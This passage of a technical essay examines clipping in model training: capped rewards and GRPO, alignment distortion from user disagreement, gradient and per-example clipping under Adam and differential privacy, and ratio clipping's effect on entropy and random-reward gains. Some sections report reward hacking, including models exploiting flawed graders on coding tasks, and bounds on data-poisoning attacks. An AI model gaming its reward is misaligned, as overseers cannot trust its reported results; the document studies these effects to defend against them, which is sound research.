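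Small differences in reward can still have large effects if the KL penalty is weak, and the main experiments used a weight of only 0.005. Under PAR, an exploit with a centred score of 10 gets 0.018 more reward than an honest answer with a score of 4. At that weight, the best policy multiplies the exploit's odds relative to the honest answer by e^3.6, or about 36. A hard ceiling of 2 would give both answers the same reward and leave their relative odds unchanged.

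GRPO can undo gradual saturation because it divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. Suppose three answers have centred scores of 5, 6 and 7. The sigmoid compresses their rewards to between 0.993 and 0.999, but after GRPO's division their advantages are −1.37, 0.36 and 1.00, compared with −1.22, 0 and 1.22 without the sigmoid. A hard ceiling of 5 or less would make all three advantages zero. GRPO's division may be why PAR did only slightly better than unmodified GRPO in Fu and colleagues' tests.

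Unmodified GRPO showed no exploitation in those tests, which the paper attributes to its lack of a critic. GRPO also limits the advantage of any answer in a group of n to √(n−1), which was 2 for the groups of five used in the tests. If four answers score 0, the fifth has an advantage of 2 whether it scores 0.1 or 1,000. The limit prevents one enormous scoring error from dominating an update, but the overrated answer still gets the strongest push in its group.

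A sigmoid also compresses large negative rewards. An answer 3 points worse than the reference gets 0.047 and one 1,000 points worse gets 0, so a terrible answer is penalized hardly more than a poor one. The logarithm of the sigmoid avoids this, because it still can't rise above 0 but gives the same two answers about −3 and −1,000. LSC uses this function and had the best single checkpoint in the comparison, but it deteriorated by the end of training. An upper bound on the reward was therefore not enough to keep training stable.

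*Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that gradually compressing the training targets worked better for Atari agents than normalizing them with Pop-Art, and that compression became the main way to handle unclipped rewards, including in Agent57, the leading Atari agent of the time.

### When users disagree

Human comparisons lose information about large differences even before anyone clips a reward. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study this with a model in which each user assigns every answer a utility, u, between 0 and 1. A user prefers answer x to answer y with probability

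1/(1 + e^(−k(u(x) − u(y))))

where k measures how reliably choices follow utilities. (They call it β, which here is the weight of a KL penalty.) They judge a training method by its distortion. This is the highest average utility that any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy that the method produces, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 is perfect.

If k = 5, and one user prefers x by 1 while ten users prefer y by 0.1 each, the total utilities are equal. The first user chooses x 99.3% of the time, a margin of 98.7 percentage points. Each of the others chooses y 62.2% of the time, and their margins add up to 245 points. The comparisons favour y by about 2.5 to 1 because one user's margin can't exceed 100 points, however strong the preference. Gölz and colleagues prove that, with one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion much below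 k/2, however many users take part.

RLHF can do far worse. A case constructed to show this has three answers, a, b and c. As an illustration, let k be 10. Almost all users assign a utility of 1 to c, 0.1 to a and 0 to b, while one user in 5,000 assigns 1 to b and 0 to the others. Nearly all the comparisons involve c, but the reference model almost never writes c and splits its answers between a and b.

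Answer b wins 0.0245% of comparisons against c, and a wins 0.0223%, so the reward model scores b slightly higher. A KL cap of ln 2 just allows training to move all the probability from a to b. The average utility is then 0.0002, whereas choosing a would have given 0.1, which is 500 times as much. In cases like this, the distortion grows exponentially with k.

Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, trace this growth to the mismatch between the answers that users compared and the answers that the reference model writes. They analyse RLHF with reward clipping, which, as Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, explain, truncates the fitted rewards before training the policy. In a representative case, they find that the distortion is of order

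k × B

up to logarithmic factors. B is an upper bound on the logarithm of the density ratio between the compared answers and the reference model's answers. If no answer is more than 10 times as common in one as in the other, B is 2.3. If the limit is a million times, B is 13.8. When the compared answers come from the reference model itself, the distortion is of order k, which is the best possible apart from a constant factor.

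The three-answer example suggests how clipping can help. The fitted rewards of a and b are both more than 8 below that of c, so a floor 5 below c's reward would make them equal. The reward would then no longer push training from a to b, and the average utility would stay at 0.05, half of the best possible. Clipping would remove the difference between the scores of a and b, which wrongly favored b.

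A developer can reduce the mismatch by collecting comparisons of the reference model's own answers. The plain-language summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes the unavoidable loss as moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. This is encouraging for handling disagreement between users, but it doesn't address exploits, because the guarantee for matched data assumes unlimited comparisons and exploits usually depend on answers that the reward model's data covered poorly.

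### Exploits that score within the cap

Suppose the ceiling is 5, an honest answer scores 4, and an exploit scores 50. The ceiling cuts the exploit's lead from 46 to 1, but with a KL penalty of β = 0.1, a lead of 1 still multiplies the exploit's odds relative to the honest answer by about 22,000. The ceiling doesn't affect an exploit that scores 4.9, and its odds rise by a factor of about 8,000.

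Capping the reward removes the incentive to exploit it only if honest answers can reach the cap too. Honest and exploitative answers then earn the same reward, and the best policy under a KL penalty keeps their relative odds as they were in the reference model. A lower cap makes such ties more common, but it also removes real differences in quality above the cap from the reward. With a cap of 3, honest answers worth 3, 4 and 5 all earn a reward of 3.

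Pass-or-fail grading is the extreme case of a capped reward, since nothing can score above a pass. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues point out that a flawed scorer can give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score. The mathematics judge that accepted a single character as a correct answer had this flaw. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that two large models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, also reliably learned to exploit rewards when trained on coding tasks that allowed it, and then did so in new tasks with a different structure.

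A flawed pass-or-fail grader does more damage on harder tasks. Suppose the reference model exploits the grader once in 10,000 attempts. If it also solves the problem honestly 10% of the time, the best policy under a very weak KL penalty uses the exploit in only 0.1% of its answers. If it solves the problem honestly once in a million attempts, the best policy uses the exploit 99% of the time. The reward never exceeds 1 in either case, so a lower cap would not help, and the developer would have to repair the grader.

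## Whose data does gradient clipping discount?

Training programs can clip the gradient of a whole batch or the gradient of each example in it. Batch clipping shrinks the influence of every example in the batch by the same factor, and developers use it to keep training stable. Per-example clipping shrinks only the large gradients, which often come from rare, difficult or mislabelled examples. Per-example clipping combined with random noise gives a proven limit on how much any one example can affect the finished model.

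### Clipping a whole batch

Batch clipping began as a remedy for exploding gradients in recurrent networks, which apply the same weights repeatedly as they read a sequence. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, explain the problem using a network with a single weight, w. Multiplying a starting value of 1 by w fifty times gives w⁵⁰, whose slope with respect to w is 50w⁴⁹. That slope is about 0.3 at w = 0.9, 50 at w = 1 and 5,300 at w = 1.1. The loss can therefore have a steep wall beside a wide valley, and an ordinary gradient step at the wall can carry the network across the valley.

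Their remedy was gradient clipping. For a batch gradient g of length ‖g‖ and a threshold c, the formula is

clip(g) = g × min(1, c/‖g‖)

The clipped step ends near the wall, where the slope is gentler and ordinary steps can continue. Under plain gradient descent, which moves the weights by the learning rate times the gradient, clipping sets a hard cap on the length of each step. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a threshold of 1, no step can be longer than 0.0003.

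### What Adam does to the threshold

Language model training rarely uses plain gradient descent. It usually relies on Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014) introduced in *Adam*, or on the variant AdamW. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square. It then moves the weight by

α × m/√v

where α is the learning rate. If every gradient becomes 100 times smaller, m and √v both shrink by a factor of 100 and the step stays the same.

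A clip that shrinks all gradients by a similar factor therefore has little effect. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) calls clipping the whole gradient before Adam "meaningless" for this reason.

That verdict is too strong for occasional spikes. Suppose a weight's gradient has long been 1 and one batch gives 100. Adam's default settings multiply the new gradient by 0.1 when adding it to m, and its square by 0.001 when adding it to v, so m rises to 10.9 and v to 11. The step is then 3.3 times its normal size. The spike also inflates v, so a thousand steps later the weight still moves at less than half its normal speed. Clipping the 100 to 1 prevents both problems. *Clipping Improves Adam-Norm and AdaGrad-Norm when the Noise Is Heavy-Tailed* (2024) identifies the same two benefits in related methods.

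The threshold still doesn't limit how far the weights move. If the gradient has long been 0.001 and jumps to 1, a threshold of 1 leaves it unchanged, and the step is again more than three times its normal size. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) traces real loss spikes to a similar process, in which v decays while gradients are small and the steps become too large. In a small transformer, this decay preceded all seven spikes. *Toward Understanding Why Adam Converges Faster Than SGD for Transformers* (2023) reports that clipping before Adam's rescaling can even lengthen the final step.

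Under Adam, the learning rate roughly limits each weight's step, and Kingma and Ba compare this limit to a trust region. This limit is loose for the network as a whole. In *Does the Mixer Matter?*, Kirouane (2026) trained a language model with 114 million weights using AdamW, a peak learning rate of 0.0003 and a clipping threshold of 1. If every weight moves by 0.0003, the whole step has a length of 3.2, more than 10,000 times what the same clip and learning rate would allow under plain gradient descent.

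Developers who want to cap the step itself can clip the update after Adam-style rescaling, as *Adafactor* (2018) does. They can also return to plain gradient descent. *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training* (2026) does this with one clip for each layer and a separate clip for the output weights of frequent tokens. The layer clip caps how much the layer changes. Together, the clips made a large learning rate safe. For a 1-billion-parameter model, the gap in loss between plain gradient descent and Adam fell from 57% to 3.5%.

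When the whole network shares a single threshold, a spike in one part shrinks the updates to all the others, so recent work also sets separate thresholds for different parts. *AGGC* (2026) gives each group of weights its own limits, based on the group's recent gradients. In *Reactive Optimizers* (2026), an AI agent supervising a training run traced 17 of 18 gradient spikes to one component and gave every block of weights its own threshold. *CAST* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) adapts the clip to the history of each weight matrix. On a 19-billion-parameter model, it had fewer spikes than nine alternatives and reached the best alternative's final loss in 7.2% fewer steps.

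### Clipping each example

None of these methods distinguishes between the examples in a batch. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) notes that a batch clip multiplies every example's contribution by the same number. An example with a very large gradient can therefore still determine the direction of the update.

If 99 examples in a batch have the gradient (1, 0) and one has (0, 10,000), the average is (0.99, 100). Clipping that average to a length of 1 gives about (0.01, 1), so the outlier almost completely controls the update. If the program instead clips each example's gradient to a length of 1 before averaging, the result is (0.99, 0.01), and the outlier has no more influence than any other example.

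Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, used per-example clipping to protect the people whose records are in a training set. Their algorithm, DP-SGD, replaces the average gradient of about L examples with

(1/L) × (Σ clip(gᵢ) + noise)

The noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of z × c for each weight, where z is a noise multiplier chosen by the developer. Adding or removing one example changes the sum by at most c, and the noise hides a change of that size. Without clipping, no fixed amount of noise would be enough, because a single gradient can be arbitrarily large.

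The result satisfies differential privacy. If two training sets differ by one example, then for any set S of possible trained models,

Pr(model in S, first training set) ≤ e^ε × Pr(model in S, second training set) + δ

With δ = 0, this is a density-ratio cap on the outcome of training, so one example can't make any trained model more than e^ε times as likely as it would have been without that example. A positive δ allows a small exception.

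This guarantee covers the whole run, unlike a limit on each update. Abadi and colleagues calculate the total privacy loss for 10,000 steps, each on a random 1% of the data, with z = 4 and δ = 0.00001. Their method gives ε = 1.26, while an earlier method gives a weaker guarantee of ε = 9.34.

### A proven limit on data poisoning

The same property protects against data poisoning, in which an attacker changes training examples to control what a model learns. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, prove that if an attacker changes k examples and δ = 0,

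expected harm after poisoning ≤ e^(kε) × expected harm before

The proof applies the definition of differential privacy k times, once for each changed example. Like the quantilizer's guarantee, this one covers any kind of harm, and it holds whatever the attacker puts in the examples. But the factor grows exponentially with k. The table assumes that training on clean data has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous model.

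| Poisoned examples | Highest chance with ε = 0.1 | With ε = 1 | With ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 in a million | 2.7 in a million | 0.3% |
| 10 | 2.7 in a million | 2.2% | No limit |
| 100 | 2.2% | No limit | No limit |

An attacker needs at least ln(τ)/ε poisoned examples to multiply the harm by τ. For a factor of a million, that is 139 examples at ε = 0.1, 14 at ε = 1 and 2 at ε = 8. The limit depends on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. A larger training set helps only because it makes a low ε easier to achieve. If a model is trained on web text, an attacker who controls a few hundred pages could exceed every limit in the table.

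DP-SGD has a positive δ, which weakens the protection further. With the values that Abadi and colleagues calculated, five poisoned examples could raise the one-in-a-million chance to about 0.27%, and most of that increase comes from δ. With ten, the bound passes 100% and offers no protection.

Ma and colleagues also designed attacks on two kinds of private learner. One adds noise to the training objective and the other adds it to the finished model. Neither clips gradients, so the experiments don't test DP-SGD directly. In a set of 317 examples, the attacks became more effective both as the number of poisoned examples rose from 20 to 100 and as ε rose from 0.1 to 0.5. With 100 of 1,598 wines poisoned, an attack at ε = 1 could push a model towards giving a poor wine a high rating. The attacks did less damage than the theorem allows, either because the theorem's limit is higher than any attack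 can reach or because better attacks exist.

### When clipping reverses the update

Clipping that limits a poisoner's influence also limits the influence of legitimate but unusual examples. Suppose that, for some weight, 90% of examples have a gradient of −1 and the other 10% have a gradient of +12. The minority might be sentences in a dialect that the model handles badly, which is why their gradients are large. The average gradient is −0.9 + 1.2 = +0.3, so training should lower the weight. If each example's gradient is clipped to a magnitude of at most 1, the average becomes −0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8. Training now raises the weight, which helps the majority but makes the model worse for the minority and on average.

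The bias depends heavily on how many examples the program averages before it clips. The table gives the average result for random batches from the same data.

| What the program clips at 1 | Average gradient |
|---|---|
| Nothing | +0.30 |
| The average of each 100 examples | +0.29 |
| The average of each 10 examples | +0.03 |
| Each example | −0.80 |

Batch clipping thus has little effect on the minority's influence if batches are large and usually include some minority examples. It can still introduce a bias when batch gradients are very uneven. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), which trains language models on random rewards, notes that such rewards give a gradient that averages zero, but the average step may not be zero after norm clipping and AdamW.

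Adam does not correct the reversal, because it cancels only a factor common to all gradients, and the reversal is a change in the relative influence of examples. *Differentially Private Generation of Small Images* (2020) finds that once the threshold is below every example's gradient length, changing it further makes no difference to private training with Adam. At that point every example has the same influence, however large its gradient was.

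The error can persist to the end of training. *Understanding Gradient Clipping in Private SGD* (Chen, Wu and Hong, 2020) gives an example in which a model fits a single number x to three data points, −3, −3 and 9. The loss for each point a is (x − a)²/2, so the average loss is lowest at the mean, x = 1. The gradients there are 4, 4 and −8, and clipping with a threshold of 1 changes them to 1, 1 and −1. Their average is then 1/3 instead of zero, so training moves x away from the mean. It settles at −2.5, close to the two matching points, and the average loss rises from 16 to about 22.

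### When the bias disappears

Chen and colleagues prove that clipping doesn't reverse the average gradient if the examples' gradients are spread symmetrically around it. Suppose the true average is again 0.3, but half of the examples have a gradient of 0.3, a quarter have −11.7 and a quarter have 12.3. With a threshold of 1, the two extreme groups cancel out and the average clipped gradient is 0.15, so learning is slower but goes in the right direction.

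The theorem guarantees progress only if some examples lie close to the average, within a quarter of the threshold. With two data points, −3 and 3, and a threshold of 1, the clipped gradients cancel at every x from −2 to 2, so training can stop anywhere in that range even though the data are symmetric.

Chen and colleagues plotted random two-dimensional projections of real gradients during private training on two datasets to see whether the gradients were symmetric. They were asymmetric at first but soon looked symmetric, which may explain why DP-SGD often works well even with a low threshold. The plots are weak evidence about minorities because each projection mixes many weights, which tends to make any distribution look symmetric, and because a group that made up 1% of the data would hardly be visible.

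Chen and colleagues also propose adding noise before clipping. In the example with gradients of −1 and +12, normal noise with a standard deviation of 50 would restore the correct sign of the average clipped gradient. But that average would be only about +0.005, while nearly every clipped value would be +1 or −1, so training would need far more data to detect the average.

Without symmetry, some bias is unavoidable. Koloskova, Hendrikx and Stich (2023), in *Revisiting Gradient Clipping*, assume only that the examples' gradients have a standard deviation of at most σ. They prove that training with a threshold of c can reduce the length of the true gradient to about

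min(σ, σ²/c)

and that for some problems it can't do better, apart from a constant factor. Smaller steps and longer training don't help. Raising the threshold does, because once c is well above σ, doubling it halves the remaining error. If no example's gradient ever exceeds some maximum, a threshold above that maximum removes the bias completely. And if the program computes the gradient from all the data at once, clipping only slows learning down.

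The same lower limit applies to DP-SGD, where the noise is proportional to the threshold c. For thresholds from 1 to 12, the average gradient in the 90–10 example is −0.9 + 0.1c, so training moves in the right direction only if c is above 9. Letting the minority correct the direction would therefore take more than nine times as much noise as a threshold of 1, for the same privacy and protection against poisoning.

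### Who loses accuracy

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, measured the effect on minorities. In one experiment, they trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits, using only 500 images of the digit 8 and about 6,000 of each other digit. They tested clipping and noise separately and together.

| Training | Accuracy on the digit 8 |
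|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97% |
| Clipping each example at 1 | 93% |
| Noise without clipping | 93% |
| Both | 77% |

With both clipping and noise, accuracy on the digit 2, which had the usual number of images, was still 98%. Clipping alone therefore accounts for only a small part of the drop in accuracy. Most of it comes from the combination, because a clipped gradient is too small to stand out from the noise.

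The gradients recorded during training support this explanation. With clipping and noise, the average gradient size, measured before clipping, fell from 23 to 11 for well-represented digits, while for the digit 8 it rose to 170 and then fell only to 110. Near the end of training, a threshold of 1 therefore shrank the gradients for the digit 8 about ten times as much as those for well-represented digits. Training longer did not close the gap in accuracy.

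Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found similar losses outside this artificial test. Private training lowered accuracy more for darker-skinned faces than for lighter-skinned ones, and more for tweets in African-American English than for those in Standard American English. A private language model trained on Reddit comments tended to predict very popular words. But small groups did not always suffer. Reptiles were relatively rare in a set of wildlife photographs, yet the private model still recognized them well.

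*Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) reports equally mixed results. In one test, DP-SGD lowered accuracy by 68 percentage points for an under-represented class and by only 7 for the others. On Adult and Dutch, two datasets about people, the minority did not always lose more accuracy. A group's size therefore doesn't reliably predict how clipping will affect it. The size of the group's gradients matters more directly, and that also depends on how difficult its examples are for the model.

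The groups that lose accuracy may also get less privacy. *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2022) calculates a separate bound on privacy loss, ε, for each example, because an example whose gradient stays below the threshold affects the model less than the general guarantee allows. In a test on photographs of faces, the average ε was 35% higher for the racial group with the lowest accuracy than for the group with the highest.

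Language models can lose a lot of accuracy too. *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2025) tested clipping and noise as a defence against attacks that reconstruct training text from gradients. On a grammatical judgement task with 8,551 training sentences, the model became significantly worse even when there was too little noise for a practically useful formal privacy guarantee. The defence also failed to stop the attack.

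### Outliers and wrong labels

Discounting large gradients is useful if they come from bad or extreme data. Nobile and Grohs (2026) use per-example clipping without privacy noise for this purpose in *Robust and Fast Training via Per-Sample Clipping*. They trained AlexNet, an older image-recognition network, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories.

| Clipping | Test accuracy | Training time |
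|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0% | 119 minutes |
| Batch | 58.8% | 122 minutes |
| Per example | 64.6% | 162 minutes |

Per-example clipping kept its advantage when all three methods ran for the same 119 minutes. Batch clipping had little effect because only about 0.13% of batch gradients exceeded its threshold. Nobile and Grohs suggest that per-example clipping worked better because it limited the very large gradients of a few examples.

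These results don't contradict the findings on minorities. Every class in CIFAR-100 has the same number of images, so none was rare. Nobile and Grohs also ran a simulation with extreme noise, in which per-example clipping did best, but the noise was symmetric. Chen and colleagues proved that clipping keeps the right direction when noise is symmetric.

Per-example clipping was too slow to be worthwhile on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 language model, so Nobile and Grohs tried a compromise that adds almost no training time. Training programs often save memory by splitting a large batch into small groups, here 64 groups of 8 sequences, and adding up the groups' gradients. Clipping each group's gradient instead of the total lowered the final loss by between 0.006 and 0.009 at three learning rates. The gain is small, and the 90–10 example suggests a risk, because clipping averages of 10 examples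 there removed nearly all of the minority's net effect on the update.

Wrong labels are harder to handle, because clipping limits the size of a mislabelled example's gradient but doesn't correct its direction. Late in training, a model fits most correct examples well, so their gradients are small. Suppose 95 correct examples have a gradient of −0.02 each and 5 mislabelled ones have +1. A threshold of 1 changes nothing, and the mislabelled examples outweigh the correct ones by 5 to 1.9. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 reduces the mislabelled total to 0.5, so the update goes in the right direction, but it would reduce the influence of five correct examples of something rare by just as much.

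*Reactive Optimizers* includes a test with much worse data. The researchers inserted four stretches of random images and labels into the training of an image classifier without telling the AI agent managing the optimizer. The first two stretches lowered the classifier's accuracy by 50 and 66 percentage points, about as much as with ordinary optimizers. Between those two stretches, the agent tried reducing the influence of high-loss batches, then switched to clipping. It later wrote a rule that holds back any batch whose loss is far above that of recent clean batches. Such a rule can exclude bad data completely, whereas clipping only weakens its influence, but it can also exclude correct data that is unfamiliar, since that can have a high loss too.

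## How does ratio clipping bias what a language model learns?

Clipping each example's gradient weakens the influence of unusual data, and ratio clipping has a similar bias against unusual tokens. Its upper limit is a multiple of a token's old probability. If that probability is μ, a token from a good answer stops contributing to the update once it has gained

ε × μ

With the usual ε of 0.2, one update can raise a token's probability by at most 20% of its current value, so a token with probability 0.5 can gain 0.1, while one with probability 0.01 can gain only 0.002. Even if the rarer token began an approach that always worked, it would need 22 updates of the maximum size to pass 0.5.

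Rare tokens also reach the limit sooner. A language model gives every possible token a score, its logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Raising a token's logit by 0.25 moves its probability from 0.5 to 0.56, a ratio of 1.12, which is within the limit. The same increase moves a rarer token from 0.01 to 0.0128, a ratio of 1.28, which is beyond it.

The lower limit doesn't cancel this effect. Training stops pushing a token at 0.9 down once it reaches 0.72, but the upper limit doesn't restrict a token that is already so likely. Clipping therefore tends to favour what the model already does. (DPPO avoids the asymmetry by limiting the change in probability instead of the ratio.)

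### How clipping changes entropy

If a model's entropy falls too far during training, its answers to a problem become nearly identical and it stops finding new solutions to learn from. Researchers call this entropy collapse. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) show in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* that clipping contributes to it, and that the upper limit lowers entropy while the lower limit raises it.

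Their analysis compares each token's surprise, s = −ln π, with the entropy H, which is the average surprise. Here π is the token's current probability. Making a token with above-average surprise more likely raises entropy, and making it less likely lowers entropy. For an idealized update, the change in entropy is proportional to

E[A(s − H)] + p × E[|A|(s − H), lower clip] − q × E[A(s − H), upper clip]

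The first term is the effect of the rewards without clipping. The second averages over negative-advantage tokens that the lower limit clips, and the third averages over positive-advantage tokens that the upper limit clips. The weights p and q are the probabilities that a token falls beyond each limit.

For example, a model that gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 has an entropy of 0.39 nats. The table shows what happens when training changes the probability of one of the rare tokens and the other two keep their relative odds.

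| Source of the token | Change without clipping | Entropy | Change with clipping | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 0.05 to 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.05 to 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Bad answer | 0.05 to 0.025 | 0.32 | 0.05 to 0.04 | 0.37 |

The upper limit leaves entropy lower than it would otherwise be, and the lower limit leaves it higher.

These signs depend on the clipped tokens being more surprising than average. That is usually true of pretrained models, because one token tends to have nearly all the probability. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the most likely token had a probability of at least 0.99 at 63% of positions before reinforcement learning and at 86% after 360 steps. When Park and colleagues started from random weights, which give nearly uniform probabilities, training on random rewards kept entropy roughly constant.

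Their proof covers only a single step on one sampled token, and for a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens it requires the most likely token to have a probability of about 98.7% or more. This excludes the positions where the model is uncertain, which account for most of the entropy. The evidence for those positions comes from experiments.

In the most controlled experiment, Park and colleagues copied the 3-billion-parameter model and its optimizer state after one gradient step. They then took the second step with neither limit, either one, or both. The lower limit alone raised entropy by 0.0005 nats per token, and the upper limit alone lowered it by 0.0016. Each limit had a similar effect when combined with the other, so an ordinary symmetric clip lowers entropy overall.

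Full training runs gave the same result. With random rewards and both limits at 0.2, entropy fell in Qwen, Llama and OLMo models, and adding a KL penalty did not change the direction of the effects. With correct rewards and no upper limit, entropy still fell over time because training made wrong answers rarer, but it was higher than with ordinary clipping.

The next table shows how this affected a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on mathematics with correct rewards. The figures are averages over four benchmarks and three training runs.

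| Clipping | Problems solved at least once in 32 attempts | Average accuracy per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Both limits at 0.2 | 53.5% | 38.0% |
| No lower limit | 50.2% | 35.6% |
| No upper limit | 58.5% | 38.2% |

Without the upper limit, the model could solve more problems given many attempts, but a typical attempt was no better. Similarly, across 15 combinations of limits tested on the smaller model, higher entropy went with solving more problems at least once but had no clear relationship with average accuracy.

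### Learning from coin flips

If clipping favours existing habits, it could change a model's behaviour even when the rewards contain no information. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) reported an apparent extreme case in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and gave each answer a reward of 1 or 0 at random, with equal probability. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers instead raised it by 29.1 points.

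Random rewards should have no effect on average, because an answer's advantage is unrelated to its content and the positive and negative pushes on each token cancel out. Shao and colleagues calculated how clipping upsets this balance. If a token's ratio has risen to 1.3, the clip removes the positive pushes but keeps the negative ones, so the average push is downwards. At a ratio of 0.7, the clip removes the negative pushes instead, so the average push is upwards.

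Clipping can push a rare token's probability up or down. For a token that starts at 0.02, the downward push begins at 0.024 and the upward push at 0.016. For a token that starts at 0.85, clipping can only push the probability up, because the upper limit would be above 1. Shao and colleagues suggested that this imbalance makes common behaviour more common. In their runs, the average probability of sampled tokens rose with clipping and stayed about the same without it.

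Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code as part of its reasoning in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without code. Training on random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%.

This also suggests why random rewards generally left the accuracy of Llama and OLMo models unchanged or lowered it. Llama models wrote no code, and one version of OLMo 2, an open model, wrote code in 98% of its answers but was right less often when it did.

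Code can't explain the whole gain, however. If every answer had used code with the original 60.9% accuracy, the score would have risen by only 11.5 points. Starting each answer with a sentence that announced a Python solution raised the score by 15.0 points without any training. Shao and colleagues noted that other habits, such as repeating text less often, could also have helped.

The evidence that clipping caused the change is mixed too. Shao and colleagues turned clipping off in three ways and did not see the same steady rise in code use and accuracy. But two of the three ways took only one gradient step per batch, which also cut the number of updates by a factor of eight. The third removed the clip from the training program, and its runs were erratic, some reaching high accuracy by chance.

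Oertell, Zhan and colleagues compared training algorithms on the same model family. With random rewards, accuracy stayed flat under RLOO and REBEL, which don't use ratio clipping. Under GRPO, it rose in one run and fell in another. They also tested GRPO without a language model, on a choice between two equally good options, and it drifted towards whichever was more likely at the start. This supports the idea of a bias towards outputs that were already likely, although GRPO differs from the other methods in more than its clip.

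### Memorized test questions

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argue that the gains came from memorized test questions. They gave models only the first 60% of each MATH-500 question. Of these questions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% word for word and answered 53.6% correctly, compared with 3.8% and 2.4% for Llama 3.1 8B. On LiveMathBench, a test released after the Qwen model, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%.

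If the model had memorized much of the test, training might only have made it better at recalling the answers. Wu and colleagues therefore generated new arithmetic problems and trained the same Qwen model on them. The model improved steadily with correct rewards, but random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable improvement.

They also found that the starting score was misleadingly low because the standard chat format, which wraps each question in conversation markers, made the untrained Qwen model much less accurate. Much of the apparent gain from training only restored the accuracy the model had without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise a similar objection to several papers on reinforcement learning, including Shao and colleagues', and argue that a trained model should at least beat what better prompting achieves without training.

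Contamination explains why scores rose on one test and not on another, but not how uninformative rewards changed the model. It is therefore compatible with a clipping bias, which could strengthen the habit of recalling a memorized answer as easily as the habit of writing code. In a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues moved closer to Wu and colleagues' position, writing that large gains from random rewards on Qwen models do not reflect real improvements in capability, but they still attribute the effect to clipping.

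### Is the clipping bias large enough?

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute the role of clipping. They repeated the random-reward experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the same main settings and found that clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. They calculated that the unclipped part of the training signal was at least 17 times as large as the part that clipping changed.

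That calculation is weaker than it looks because it compares sizes and ignores direction. Random noise mostly cancels out over many updates, while a consistent bias adds up. If the noise in each update is 17 times the bias, the accumulated bias is as large as the accumulated noise after about 17², or 289, updates, which is close to the 300 steps that Shao and colleagues trained for.

Chen and colleagues' experiments are stronger evidence. Over several runs, accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it, so clipping can't be necessary for the gains. Chen and colleagues agree with Park and colleagues that clipping lowers entropy under random rewards. Without clipping, entropy rose, and accuracy could rise at the same time.

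The rise in entropy occurs because random pushes cancel on average but their squares don't, which leaves a small effect that depends on how concentrated the model's probabilities are. With two options, Chen and colleagues find that unclipped training on random rewards lowers entropy on average if the likelier option has a probability below 82.4%, and raises it if the probability is higher. Language models are usually in the second group.

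They also found gains outside the Qwen-Math family. A Llama model that had learned from DeepSeek's R1 improved on MATH-500, and QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, improved early in training on difficult competition problems. A smaller Qwen-Math model did not improve in the same way. The Llama result is imperfect evidence against contamination because, according to Chen and colleagues, the model's base and its teacher were both contaminated with MATH-500.

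Their own explanation is that random rewards do less damage to strong models. If n of G answers to a prompt are correct, correct rewards would give the correct ones a total advantage, before normalization, of

n(G − n)/G

Random rewards lose exactly this amount on average. With 16 answers, the amount lost is 4 if half are correct and about 0.9 if 15 are. This explains why training is more stable when a model is usually right, but not why accuracy should rise, because losing all of the useful signal leaves an average of zero however strong the model is.

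### Evidence from 2026

*Probe with Participation Trophies*, from September 2026, gives evidence against all the single-cause explanations. Random rewards improved OLMo 2 on newly generated arithmetic problems, so memorized test answers can't explain every gain.

The paper also separated the effect of answer quality from the effect of the model being trained. It trained two versions of the same model on identical answers with identical random rewards. One version was from the end of pretraining, and the other was from slightly later, after some training on more selective data.

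| Source of the answers | Average gain, earlier version | Average gain, later version |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 0.6 points | 4.5 points |
| Later version | 2.9 points | 13.7 points |

The later version gained more from either set. The number of correct answers that random rewards happened to favour was the same for both, so Chen and colleagues' account can't explain that difference.

In another test, the training questions were random tokens. When the prompt kept an instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy from 20.5% to 68.5%. When the whole prompt was random, accuracy never went above 23%. The instruction seems to have prompted useful behaviour that chance rewards could then strengthen.

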